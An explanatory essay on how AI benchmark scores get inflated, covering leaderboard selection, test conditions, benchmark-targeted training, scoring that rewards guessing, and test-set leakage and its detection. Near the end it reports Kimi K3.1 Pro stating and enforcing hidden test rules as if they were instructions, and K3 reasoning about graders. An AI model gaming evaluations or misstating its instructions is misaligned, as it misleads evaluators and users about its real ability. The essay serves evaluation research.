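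Blum and Hardt calculate that when contestants use earlier scores this way, the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. That is far faster than it would grow if contestants fixed their entries in advance, and it is one reason some competitions limit submissions. Most contestants aren't trying to extract the answers, though. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting (fitting a model to the quirks of one test set) in data from a photo quality contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions. The leaderboard's errors were generally no larger than chance would produce.

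A developer can also overuse a test without changing the model. Some programs automatically try many prompts on benchmark questions and keep the one that scores best. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, point out that users need to know how well the chosen prompt will do on new questions, which its winning score doesn't measure. They tested eleven open models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and used separate questions to choose prompts and to score them. Separating the questions could change whether a tuned prompt appeared better than the default.

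### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. Visitors write their own prompts, so there is no fixed set of questions. The site turns their votes into ratings that account for each opponent's strength. A model rated 17 points above another should win about 52% of their contests, and one rated 100 points above, about 64%.

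In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an LMArena rating of 1417. That was above OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Testers then discovered that the rated model wasn't the one Meta had released. Simon Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the arena model was customised "to optimize for human preference". Meta's announcement, which Willison also quotes, did attribute the rating to an "experimental chat version", but listed the rating among Maverick's strengths.

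Meta's released model ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, The Decoder (2025) reported. The drop in rank may exaggerate the difference in quality, because the gaps between models were often marginal. The Decoder also noted that the arena placed the older Qwen 2.5 above widely used Anthropic models. The difference arose mainly because Meta had made one model to please voters and then used its rating to promote another, rather than because of luck.

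Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* showed how extensively companies tested models on the arena before releasing them. Many of its researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete there. They analysed 2 million contests involving 243 models from 42 developers. From January to March 2025, they collected random contests from the site to identify the makers of unreleased models. They found 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Meta's total was 43 when they included the arena's separate leaderboard for images. The arena let companies withhold the scores of versions they chose not to release.

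To estimate the advantage, the researchers simulated a company that tests many versions and keeps the best. The paper reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions and a gain of about 100 points from testing only 10. Both results depend on how much the researchers made the simulated versions vary, so neither measures what happened on the arena.

They also ran a real test, entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

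LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the gap between the identical copies is within the margin of error, about 20 points either way for each score. That is correct, but a company that can choose among such scores will choose one inflated by luck. If the margins are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the highest score among 27 equally good versions would be about 21 points too high on average.

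LMArena estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says it fades as new votes come in. If a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. It also denies favouring large companies. Its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models that year.

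LMArena has the better argument about pure luck. Votes cast after a company chooses a version can't affect that choice, so they gradually correct a lucky score. They don't correct for a company choosing the version that best suits arena voters, because those voters will go on preferring it. Willison had a related complaint about an earlier, shorter reply, in which LMArena stressed that it only published scores for models that companies released. He said this ignored that a company could test dozens of versions, publish the best score and quietly withdraw the rest, which also hides how well they did.

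### Test conditions that change the score

A company can also get a higher score by changing the test conditions. This matters most for agent benchmarks, in which a model installs software, runs programs and edits files, because the computer it uses is part of the test.

In February 2026 Anthropic measured this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks done on a computer's command line. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes six set-ups that used the same Claude model, harness and tasks, and differed only in computing resources. The score was 6 points higher with no resource limit than in the strictest set-up, which stopped a task as soon as it used more than the benchmark's recommended memory or processing power.

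The extra resources at first mainly reduced crashes, then helped the model solve more tasks. With up to three times the recommended amount, fewer tasks crashed (2.1% instead of 5.8%), but the score barely changed because the model would have failed most of those tasks anyway. Beyond that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while crashes fell by only 1.6 points, so the model was solving tasks it couldn't solve before. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a standard set of large software packages. This works on a machine with plenty of memory, but on a machine with little, the memory runs out before the model has written any code.

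The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leads under 3 points on agent benchmarks unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0 and now allows eight hours for every task.

The choice of harness can also create or hide a gap between two models. Snorkel AI lists results on Terminal-Bench 2.1 for two harnesses, the benchmark's own Terminus 2 and Google's Gemini CLI. With Terminus 2, Gemini 3 Pro scored 73.9% and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65.6%. With Gemini CLI, both scored 65.8%. A buyer who saw only the Terminus 2 results would think the newer model was clearly worse. Corrections to the tasks also affect scores, since one pairing of model and harness gained 12.1 points between versions 2.0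 and 2.1.

Access to outside information can have an even larger effect. When Cursor, which makes a coding tool, restricted Claude Opus 4.8's internet access and removed the project's change history, the model's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

Testers sometimes leave tasks out. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models because of technical problems. A score of 70% on 477 tasks could mean anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, depending on how many of the other 23 the model would have solved.

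Companies' launch announcements combine results from many such set-ups. In the first week of September 2026, four companies published scores on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. Anthropic reported 67.4% for Fable 5.1, Google 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Marie (2026) shows in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that these figures didn't come from one controlled comparison. Google and Meta state that they took some competitors' scores from public leaderboards or the competitors' own announcements. OpenAI's table repeats a whole row of Anthropic's figures, which strongly suggests that it did the same.

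Marie sees nothing wrong with quoting a published score if the source is clear and the test was the same. It becomes unfair when a company tests its new model with the latest harness, the highest effort setting and a long search for the best configuration, then compares the result with rivals' older scores. The company has had many chances to find a lucky or favourable set-up for its own model and none for the others.

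The two companies' tables also disagree about the same models:

| Model and benchmark | Anthropic's figure | Meta's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| Opus 5 on AutomationBench | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Gaps of more than 20 points between the two companies' AutomationBench scores for the same model must come mainly from the test conditions or the version of the benchmark. Opus 5 is ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol in both companies' figures, even though one company's scores are at least nearly double the other's.

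### Why rankings held up on ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had competed on the same ImageNet photographs for almost a decade, and many had adjusted their models directly to improve their test scores. In the best-known study of test reuse, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked how much this had inflated scores. They built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, and tested models from the whole period on them. They took the new images from the original sources and hired people to check the ImageNet labels with the original instructions.

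Every model did worse on the new tests, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. Chance can't explain this, because the new ImageNet test had 10,000 images and a margin of error of about one point. But the models' order hardly changed, and the progress between old and new models was real. AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best model in the study fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The gap between them was 26.4 points on the old test and 28.2 on the new one.

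The later models' scores fell slightly less than the early models' did. If years of reuse had inflated the scores, the later models' should have fallen the most, because their developers had seen the most earlier results. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were a little harder, and they could reproduce the original scores almost exactly by using only the easiest of them. This is strong evidence that heavy reuse of a test doesn't always do much harm.

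It is weaker evidence about today's leaderboards, partly because the scores on them are much closer together. The ImageNet models' original scores ranged from 21% to 83%, so a small error could barely change the overall order. But among the top models, which were separated by fractions of a point, the leader fell to third on the new test and the fourth-placed model rose to first. Buyers of language models mostly choose among models whose scores are this close.

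The more important difference is the one Hardt pointed out: the ImageNet models shared their training data, and language models don't. A language model's score therefore has another part:

score = ability + preparation + error

If preparation adds the same amount to every model's score, it doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose instead that one model has an ability of 75 and gains 1 point from preparation, while another has an ability of 73 and gains 5. The weaker model then ranks first, 78 to 76. Adding more questions of the same kind would reduce the random error in the scores but leave the ranking wrong.

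An experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggests how large such differences can be. The researchers trained versions of the same model on equal amounts of data but varied the share that came from the arena. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, an automated benchmark of 500 arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that an AI model judged the answers, so the result doesn't show a gain with human voters. The objection is fair, but the experiment still shows that developers with equally good starting models could get very different scores on a benchmark.

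Developers don't have equal access to this kind of data. By the paper's estimate, OpenAI received 20.4% of all arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with openly available weights received 29.7% between them.

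## What training toward a benchmark does to a model

Outsiders rarely know how much a company prepared its model for a benchmark, so they can't work out the effect of preparation from published scores. Researchers can measure that effect by training models themselves and changing one thing at a time. They have mostly done this with models much smaller than today's leading commercial ones.

### Choosing training text to match a benchmark

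Developers filter out most of the web pages they collect before pre-training. They usually judge a filter by training a model on the pages it keeps and checking the model's benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), an Apple study, tested choosing pages for their resemblance to benchmark questions, without this trial and error.

The researchers began with a sample of 10 million documents, less than 0.1% of the collection. They used a program called an embedding model to convert each document and each of more than 14,000 benchmark questions into a list of numbers. Texts about similar things get similar lists. They then ranked all 10 million documents by their similarity to each question. A document's score was its best rank for any question, so a document very close to one question scored higher than a document fairly close to many. To reach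 the top tenth, a document had to be among the 200 or so closest to at least one question.

Comparing every page in the full collection with every question would have taken too much computing, so the researchers trained a small, fast classifier on the scored sample to recognise pages likely to be in the top tenth. They ran it on the whole collection and trained language models on the highest-scoring 10% of the text.

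The method doesn't depend on leaked test questions. The researchers matched pages to practice questions, which many benchmark makers publish separately from the test. In one of their two web collections, they also removed pages that overlapped with the test itself. Matching pages to the real test questions instead raised the average score only from 62.3 to 62.4. Even the best-matched pages were only moderately similar to the questions, so the models were learning from relevant text rather than copied answers.

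The researchers trained over 500 models and compared them on a set of ten standard benchmarks called Core, which includes MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. Models trained on the matched text reached the same accuracy as models trained on text from DCLM-Baseline, a leading existing filter, with only 55% as much computing, a 1.8-fold gain in efficiency. On the second web collection, the gain was 2.5-fold. Compared with unfiltered text, it was 4.7-fold on both collections.

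The gain over unfiltered text ranged from 1.8-fold on Winogrande, a test of language understanding, to 10.4-fold on the easier of ARC's two sets of school science questions. The researchers suggest that matching works best when specific documents contain the facts needed to answer a test's questions.

### Narrow and broad targets

The researchers then checked what the matched models could do elsewhere. They used 39 other benchmarks, called Noncore, and models with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). These are the average scores on the first web collection:

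| Training text | Core | Noncore |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to Core | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Matched to Noncore | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| Chosen by DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Matching to Core raised the Core average by 1.7 points and lowered the Noncore average by 2.1, compared with the existing filter. A developer who looked only at Core would have picked the model that did worst on the wider set. Core covers world knowledge, common sense and language understanding, so a developer could easily mistake its average for a measure of general ability. If general ability is the target, this is benchmaxxing, and it resembles the strong form of Goodhart's law.

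The evidence that broad targets produce broad ability is more modest. The model matched to Noncore did well on Noncore, as expected, so the fair test is Core, which its training text was not chosen to match. On Core, it beat the existing filter by 0.2 points, and by 0.7 points when the text came from the second web collection. Aiming at many diverse tests therefore matched or slightly beat a good general filter on unfamiliar tasks. In smaller training runs, increasing the target benchmarks from one to five didn't improve Core scores, but adding more did.

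Aiming at a single benchmark had much larger side effects. In these smaller runs, the model aimed at HellaSwag, a test of common sense, scored 61.5% on it, the highest score in the comparison, but only 28.7% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The model aimed at MMLU scored 53.0% on that test but fell to 50.8% on HellaSwag. Some gains transferred to similar tests. Training on text matched to SciQ, a set of science questions, led to a score of 51.2% on ARC's harder questions, almost as high as the 51.4% from text matched to those questions.

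These trade-offs arise partly because the researchers kept a fixed share of the text, so keeping more of one kind left less room for others. The best share to keep rose with the computing used in training, from about 3% at 10²⁰ operations to 30% at 10²³. Larger models may therefore lose less when developers aim at a narrow set of tests, but the researchers didn't test this directly. They also used only English text and didn't check whether the differences survive post-training, so the size of the loss may be quite different in a commercial model.

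The paper presents its method as a faster version of what developers already do. For example, the makers of DCLM-Baseline chose the pages it imitates by testing candidates against benchmarks. But DCLM-Baseline did almost as well on Noncore as the model aimed at Noncore, which suggests that this indirect tuning does less harm than matching every page to a test question.

### Giving every model the same practice

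If a model leads because of its preparation, its lead should shrink when its rivals get the same preparation. In July 2024 Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues published a test of this idea, using the 56 base models in which they had found that newer models did better on MMLU. On GSM8K, the mathematics test, the newer models' lead was even larger, at 19 points. The researchers estimated these leads with the equation

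accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is the compute used in pre-training, c is the value of log C at which models start to beat guessing, and α is how fast accuracy rises with log C past that point. The variable N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead in accuracy over older models with the same compute.

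The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before testing it. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' lead fell to 0.5 points on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero. The older models improved much more, which suggests that the newer ones had already been trained on similar data.

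To test whether practice alone could produce such a lead, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained a copy of each older model on the same material. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. When they then trained both groups further, the gap shrank to 0.6 points. This is strong evidence that practice can account for the whole lead, though it doesn't show how any particular company's model got its score.

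The adjustment also reduced the measured progress. The researchers compared the best accuracy available at each level of computing before and after November 2023, and after equal practice the improvement was about a sixth of what it had seemed. This comparison leaves out another kind of progress, because newer models were often smaller but trained on more text. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters closely matched Llama 2 with 70 billion, using similar computing in pre-training, and it is much cheaper to run.

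Practice also reduced the amount of pre-training at which an ability seemed to appear. Small models do no better than guessing on MMLU, and scores start to climb only once pre-training passes a certain amount of computing, a pattern researchers call emergence. Among the older models, scores started to climb at about 10²² operations. After practice on 64,000 examples, they started to climb at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly a twentieth as much. So some of what looked like a sudden new ability in larger models was an ability to handle the test's format, which smaller models could learn with a little training.

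A follow-up, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026), extended the experiment to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. The researchers trained a separate version of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 in all, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 before this training to 0.76 after it, so two benchmarks typically agreed on 88% of model pairs instead of 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics tests, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

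The extra training seems to bring out differences that the base models already had, rather than simply making the models more alike. To test whether greater similarity explained the results, Zhang and colleagues measured how well base models predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. The rankings on this task before any extra training agreed well with the benchmark rankings afterwards, with an average τ of 0.78. For models that developers had already turned into assistants, the average was only 0.51, so text prediction is a poor guide to their potential.

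Both studies needed models whose weights researchers could train further. The first covers models of up to 70 billion parameters, and the second up to 14 billion. They can't show how much of the gap between today's leading commercial models comes from preparation for benchmarks.

### Scoring rules that teach guessing

A benchmark's scoring rule can also encourage bad behavior. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is one reason models keep making confident false statements, known as hallucinations. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date each time.

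Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On average, guessing then earns

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 points,

while admitting ignorance earns 0. If the benchmark instead deducts a point for each error, guessing earns

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 points,

and "I don't know", still worth 0, becomes the better answer.

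Under accuracy-only scoring, guessing pays however small the chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks tell the model how confident it should be before answering. If that threshold is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% gives the one-point penalty in the example, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of nine points.

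The scoring rule matters when developers use scores to choose between versions of a model. Suppose two versions can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. One responds "I don't know" to the other 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 of them right. On accuracy, the guessing version wins 64 to 60, even though it has no more knowledge and gives 36 false answers. If each false answer loses a point, its score falls to 28, while the other version still scores 60. A developer who picks the version with the higher accuracy will release the less reliable model, and its 4 extra points are score inflation if the benchmark is meant to measure knowledge.

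Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give that answer partial credit, but possibly less than a fair answer containing false statements would get. The researchers doubt that more hallucination tests will help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing, so they want those benchmarks, including SWE-bench, to penalize errors.

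Artificial Analysis (2025) makes a similar complaint about scoring but differs on when models should risk being wrong. It argues that models should never make up facts, but that in other work, such as writing new software features, an attempt that might fail can still be useful. This seems right when a programmer can easily test the code and throw it away, but a penalty makes more sense when mistakes are hard to spot.

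Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that pre-training produces errors even when the training text is entirely accurate. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the work, says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but give developers a reason not to train models to stop guessing.

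That claim rests on reasoning about incentives. In his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala describes the paper of the same name, which he co-wrote, as "entirely theoretical". The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in real models comes from the way benchmarks score them.

### How often leading models guess

The best recent figures on guessing come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software engineering. Its main score adds points for correct answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and leaves refusals at zero. It also reports a "hallucination rate":

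wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of everything the model says is false.

The rates varied widely among leading models in autumn 2026. In November, Artificial Analysis measured 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. In late October, the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, compared with 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort.

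Penalising errors also changed which model came first. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but a net score of only 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54. That score and its hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% right and only about 5% wrong. Which model is better depends on how much worse a false answer is for the user than no answer.

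A low hallucination rate is not enough to make a model useful. A model can get a low rate by refusing nearly every question it can't answer, even if it can answer very few. In September, on an earlier version of the questions, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

These figures fit Kalai and colleagues' argument, but they don't prove that benchmarks cause guessing. The companies compete on many of the same tests scored on accuracy, yet their rates range from 4% to 59%. Something else must account for much of the difference, such as the training data or how cautious each company wants its product to be.

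Rates can also change quickly within one company. At maximum effort, OpenAI's fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports a rate of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, far above the rates for the Gemini 4 models, though the questions have changed since then. The companies may have started to penalise wrong answers in training, which would support the theory, but outsiders can't check whether they did.

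Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a 10% weight in its overall index and avoiding hallucinations a 5% weight. In the earlier example, the cautious version would earn 6 points for accuracy and 5 for never answering wrongly, or 11 in total, while the guesser would earn 6.4 for accuracy and nothing for caution. A company that wants a high place in this index therefore has a reason to teach its models to refuse, so a falling hallucination rate could partly reflect preparation for the test. To isolate the effect of scoring, researchers would need to train copies of the same model under both rules and compare how often they guess in ordinary use.

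### When practice teaches a useful skill

A defender of training on the test task could say that it teaches a model something useful, such as how to work through a mathematics problem. Customers also use the model they are sold, without first giving competing models the same training. Zhang and colleagues accept much of this, and say that ordinary testing remains the right way to judge whether a model is ready to use. A newer model that solves 19% more of the problems in GSM8K than an older one is more useful to someone who needs such problems solved.

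But it is weak evidence of a better method for building models. The older models caught up after practice on about 200 million tokens (pieces of words), whereas developers pre-train models on trillions. A company that plans to train the model further on its own tasks shouldn't pay extra for a head start it could reproduce cheaply.

Some of what a model learns from practice isn't useful outside the test. Skill with lettered answer options helps on MMLU, but few people ask questions in that format. Guessing raises accuracy scores but makes a model less trustworthy. Learning even a useful skill can make a model worse at other things, as happened with the model that did best on HellaSwag but barely beat chance on MMLU.

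The objection is therefore strongest when a gain transfers to other tasks of the same kind and other abilities don't suffer. The equal-practice experiments show that older models could quickly learn to do as well as newer ones on GSM8K's word problems, but not whether either group had become better at mathematics more generally.

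## When test questions and answers leak into training

The practice material in those experiments only resembled the benchmarks. If the actual questions and answers leak into training, a model can score well just by repeating the answers.

### How test material gets in

Benchmarks made from public material, such as SWE-bench, leak easily. Deleting the benchmark from the training data doesn't solve this, because later versions of each code project contain the bug fix and the release notes describe it. OpenAI found an example in GPT-5.2. The tests for one Django task require a new option, `edit_only`, which the bug report doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this option around version 4.1.

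Whole question sets also circulate as files, because benchmark makers publish them for others to use and anyone can copy them to another website. In one run, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered a question from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and then carried on through the test set in order. Of the next 15 questions it wrote, 14 matched the originals completely. Web pages that discuss single questions would be unlikely to preserve that order, so the model probably trained on a copy of the file. This doesn't show whether anyone included the file in the training data on purpose.

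Test questions can also leak less visibly through synthetic data, meaning training examples written by another model. If that model has memorised test questions, it may present them as new examples, and a developer may train on them without ever having handled the benchmark. ERNIE's behaviour suggests that this can happen, since it wrote out test questions that nobody had asked for.

OpenAI recommends protecting benchmark files with passwords and filtering training data for canary strings. A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that benchmark makers put in their files so that developers can find copies in their training data and delete them. This works only if people who copy the questions keep the string and developers filter for it. It can't detect reworded questions or fixes in a software project's history.

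### How investigators detect it

One clue is a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a text:

loss = −(1/T) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and at 90% the loss is about 0.11. If the loss is much lower on a benchmark's questions than on similar questions the model can't have seen, the model may have trained on them. However, the benchmark's questions may be easier to predict, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* warns that low loss need not mean memorisation.

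Investigators can also give a model the first half of a question and check whether it completes the rest word for word. This check is more specific, but a model may be able to guess much of the second half from the first. A drop in accuracy on a fresh test is weaker evidence of leakage, because practice on similar questions can cause it too.

The strongest evidence of leakage is a model writing out a complete test question and its answer when neither was in its input. Even a model that picked the right next token 90% of the time would write a given 100-token question without a mistake only about 3 times in 100,000.

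### Letting models write past their answers

The GAIR researchers looked for this kind of evidence in four base models with publicly available weights: Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base. They used 20 benchmarks covering common sense, reasoning, code, mathematics and science.

In an ordinary test, the software stops a base model once it has answered the question that follows the worked examples. The researchers removed the stopping rules, so each model kept writing until it reached a length limit. Base models normally continue by inventing more questions in the same format. The researchers checked whether these extra questions matched others in the benchmark's test set, excluding any already in the input.

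The researchers counted a test example as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, all its answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer together. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. For HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, and a different working program didn't count. After answering one HumanEval problem, ERNIE wrote out the next four with their solutions, including the misspelling "examble" from the original.

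These are the shares of test examples that leaked on seven of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek | Hy3 | MiMo | ERNIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WinoGrande | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

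The WinoGrande figures are not evidence of leakage. The benchmark consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers. In one pair, Sarah is a much better surgeon than Maria, and the question is who always got the "easier" cases or, in the second sentence, the "harder" ones. A model that has just read one sentence can write the other without having seen it before. This would explain why all four models produced about the same share of matches.

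A model could score zero in the table even if its training data contained test questions. The researchers could detect only what a model wrote before it reached the length limit, which was 256 tokens on MMLU. A model that had seen the questions in random order might never continue from one to the next. The strict rule also excludes partial recall. DeepSeek's model reproduced 22.0% of HumanEval's problem descriptions in full, but it reproduced both the description and the benchmark's solution for only 9.1% of the problems.

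### What the Anti-Hack score measures

To find out how much of each score depended on leaked examples, the researchers ran the benchmarks again in the normal way and then gave every leaked example a zero:

Anti-Hack score = points earned on examples not found to have leaked / number of all examples

The averages over the 20 benchmarks changed as follows:

| Model | Original | Anti-Hack | Change |
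|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE | 85.17 | 68.55 | −16.62 |
| MiMo | 80.01 | 75.03 | −4.98 |
| Hy3 | 79.86 | 78.55 | −1.31 |
| DeepSeek | 77.95 | 76.48 | −1.47 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. About a third of the small losses for Hy3 and DeepSeek came from WinoGrande, where the researchers still scored matches as zero. These two models therefore depended on leaked examples even less than the table suggests.

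The Anti-Hack score is a lower bound on a model's ability, because a leaked example scores zero even if the model could have solved it unaided. On HumanEval, ERNIE's score fell from 100 to 3.66. Of the 164 problems, 158 had leaked, so only six could still count. ERNIE solved all six, which gave it the highest possible score.

GPQA-Main, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, allows a rougher but more useful estimate of the inflation. The published percentages imply that ERNIE answered 118 of the 155 leaked questions correctly (76%) and 147 of the other 293 (50%). Its original score was 59.15%. Its Anti-Hack score, which gives no credit for leaked questions but still divides by all 448, was 32.81%. If the two groups of questions were equally hard, ERNIE would have scored about 50% without leakage, close to the other three models' 47.5% to 50.9%. Leakage would then have raised its score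 by about 9 points, while the Anti-Hack score lowers it by 26. The leaked questions could have been easier, which the researchers could check by comparing the other models' results on the two groups.

ERNIE's last place therefore doesn't show that it is the weakest of the four. HumanEval, OpenBookQA, GSM8K and GPQA-Main together account for 14 of the 16.6 points it lost. Without these four and the three other coding benchmarks, ERNIE's original scores on the other 13 average 84.3, compared with 81.2 for MiMo, the next best. Undetected leakage may have raised that average too, but the Anti-Hack ranking is no more reliable as a measure of ability.

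The Anti-Hack score is also a true floor only if the researchers found every leaked example. HumanEval+ uses the same 164 problems as HumanEval with more thorough tests, but its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of the HumanEval+ problem descriptions, but matched both the description and the reference solution for only 6.1% of the problems. It therefore kept an Anti-Hack score of 78.66 on HumanEval+, compared with 3.66 on HumanEval. The HumanEval+ score may well be too high, and the HumanEval score is almost certainly too low.

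Leakage in base models also affects researchers who don't use leaderboards. They often compare training methods by applying them to an open base model and measuring the gain on tests such as GSM8K. A model that has memorised most of GSM8K is a poor starting point for that comparison.

### Hidden rules in an agent's reasoning

The paper compares four base models at one moment, which can't establish its title's claim that leakage is accelerating. Two successive models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI provide better evidence of change. The company released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the newer model is a post-trained version of the older one.

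In November 2026 Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker published *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*, a report for R40 Research on the model's work on Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose tests a model can't see while it works. As *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* summarises their results, K3.1 Pro stated rules found only in the hidden tests, as if they were part of its instructions, in 23.3% of its attempts. K3 never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task file to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept applying the old rule. This is hard to explain as a lucky guess, because a model working only from the task would have followed the edited file.

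The GAIR researchers repeated the check with one attempt per task, using an AI judge to find hidden rules in the models' reasoning. K3.1 Pro stated at least one on 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%), and K3 on 1 of 63 (1.6%). The 14.3% is a share of tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with the R40 figure, which is a share of attempts. They also asked each model to list its instructions and wrote the beginning of its reasoning for it. K3.1 Pro included hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%), and K3 on 6 of 66 (9.1%).

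Some of these cases may be informed guesses. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but doesn't specify how high or low each voice may go. K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Music textbooks give typical ranges, so this example would be weak evidence by itself.

Another case, a task about beta radiation in food, is harder to dismiss. K3.1 Pro rejected an extra correction to its calculation, despite a concern about the physics, on the grounds that its instructions ruled this out. The task contained no such rule, and the uncorrected answer passed the hidden test.

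LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes a different habit that K3 had already shown. In 2,544 recorded attempts at biology tasks, K3 frequently reasoned about what a "grader" might want, even when there wasn't one. Many kinds of practice can teach a model to guess what graders reward, but a model needs some contact with a particular test to know its unstated limits. Because K3 rarely stated hidden rules and K3.1 Pro often did, that contact most likely came during the extra post-training. The tests are hidden only from the model during a run, and a developer can read them, as the GAIR researchers did.

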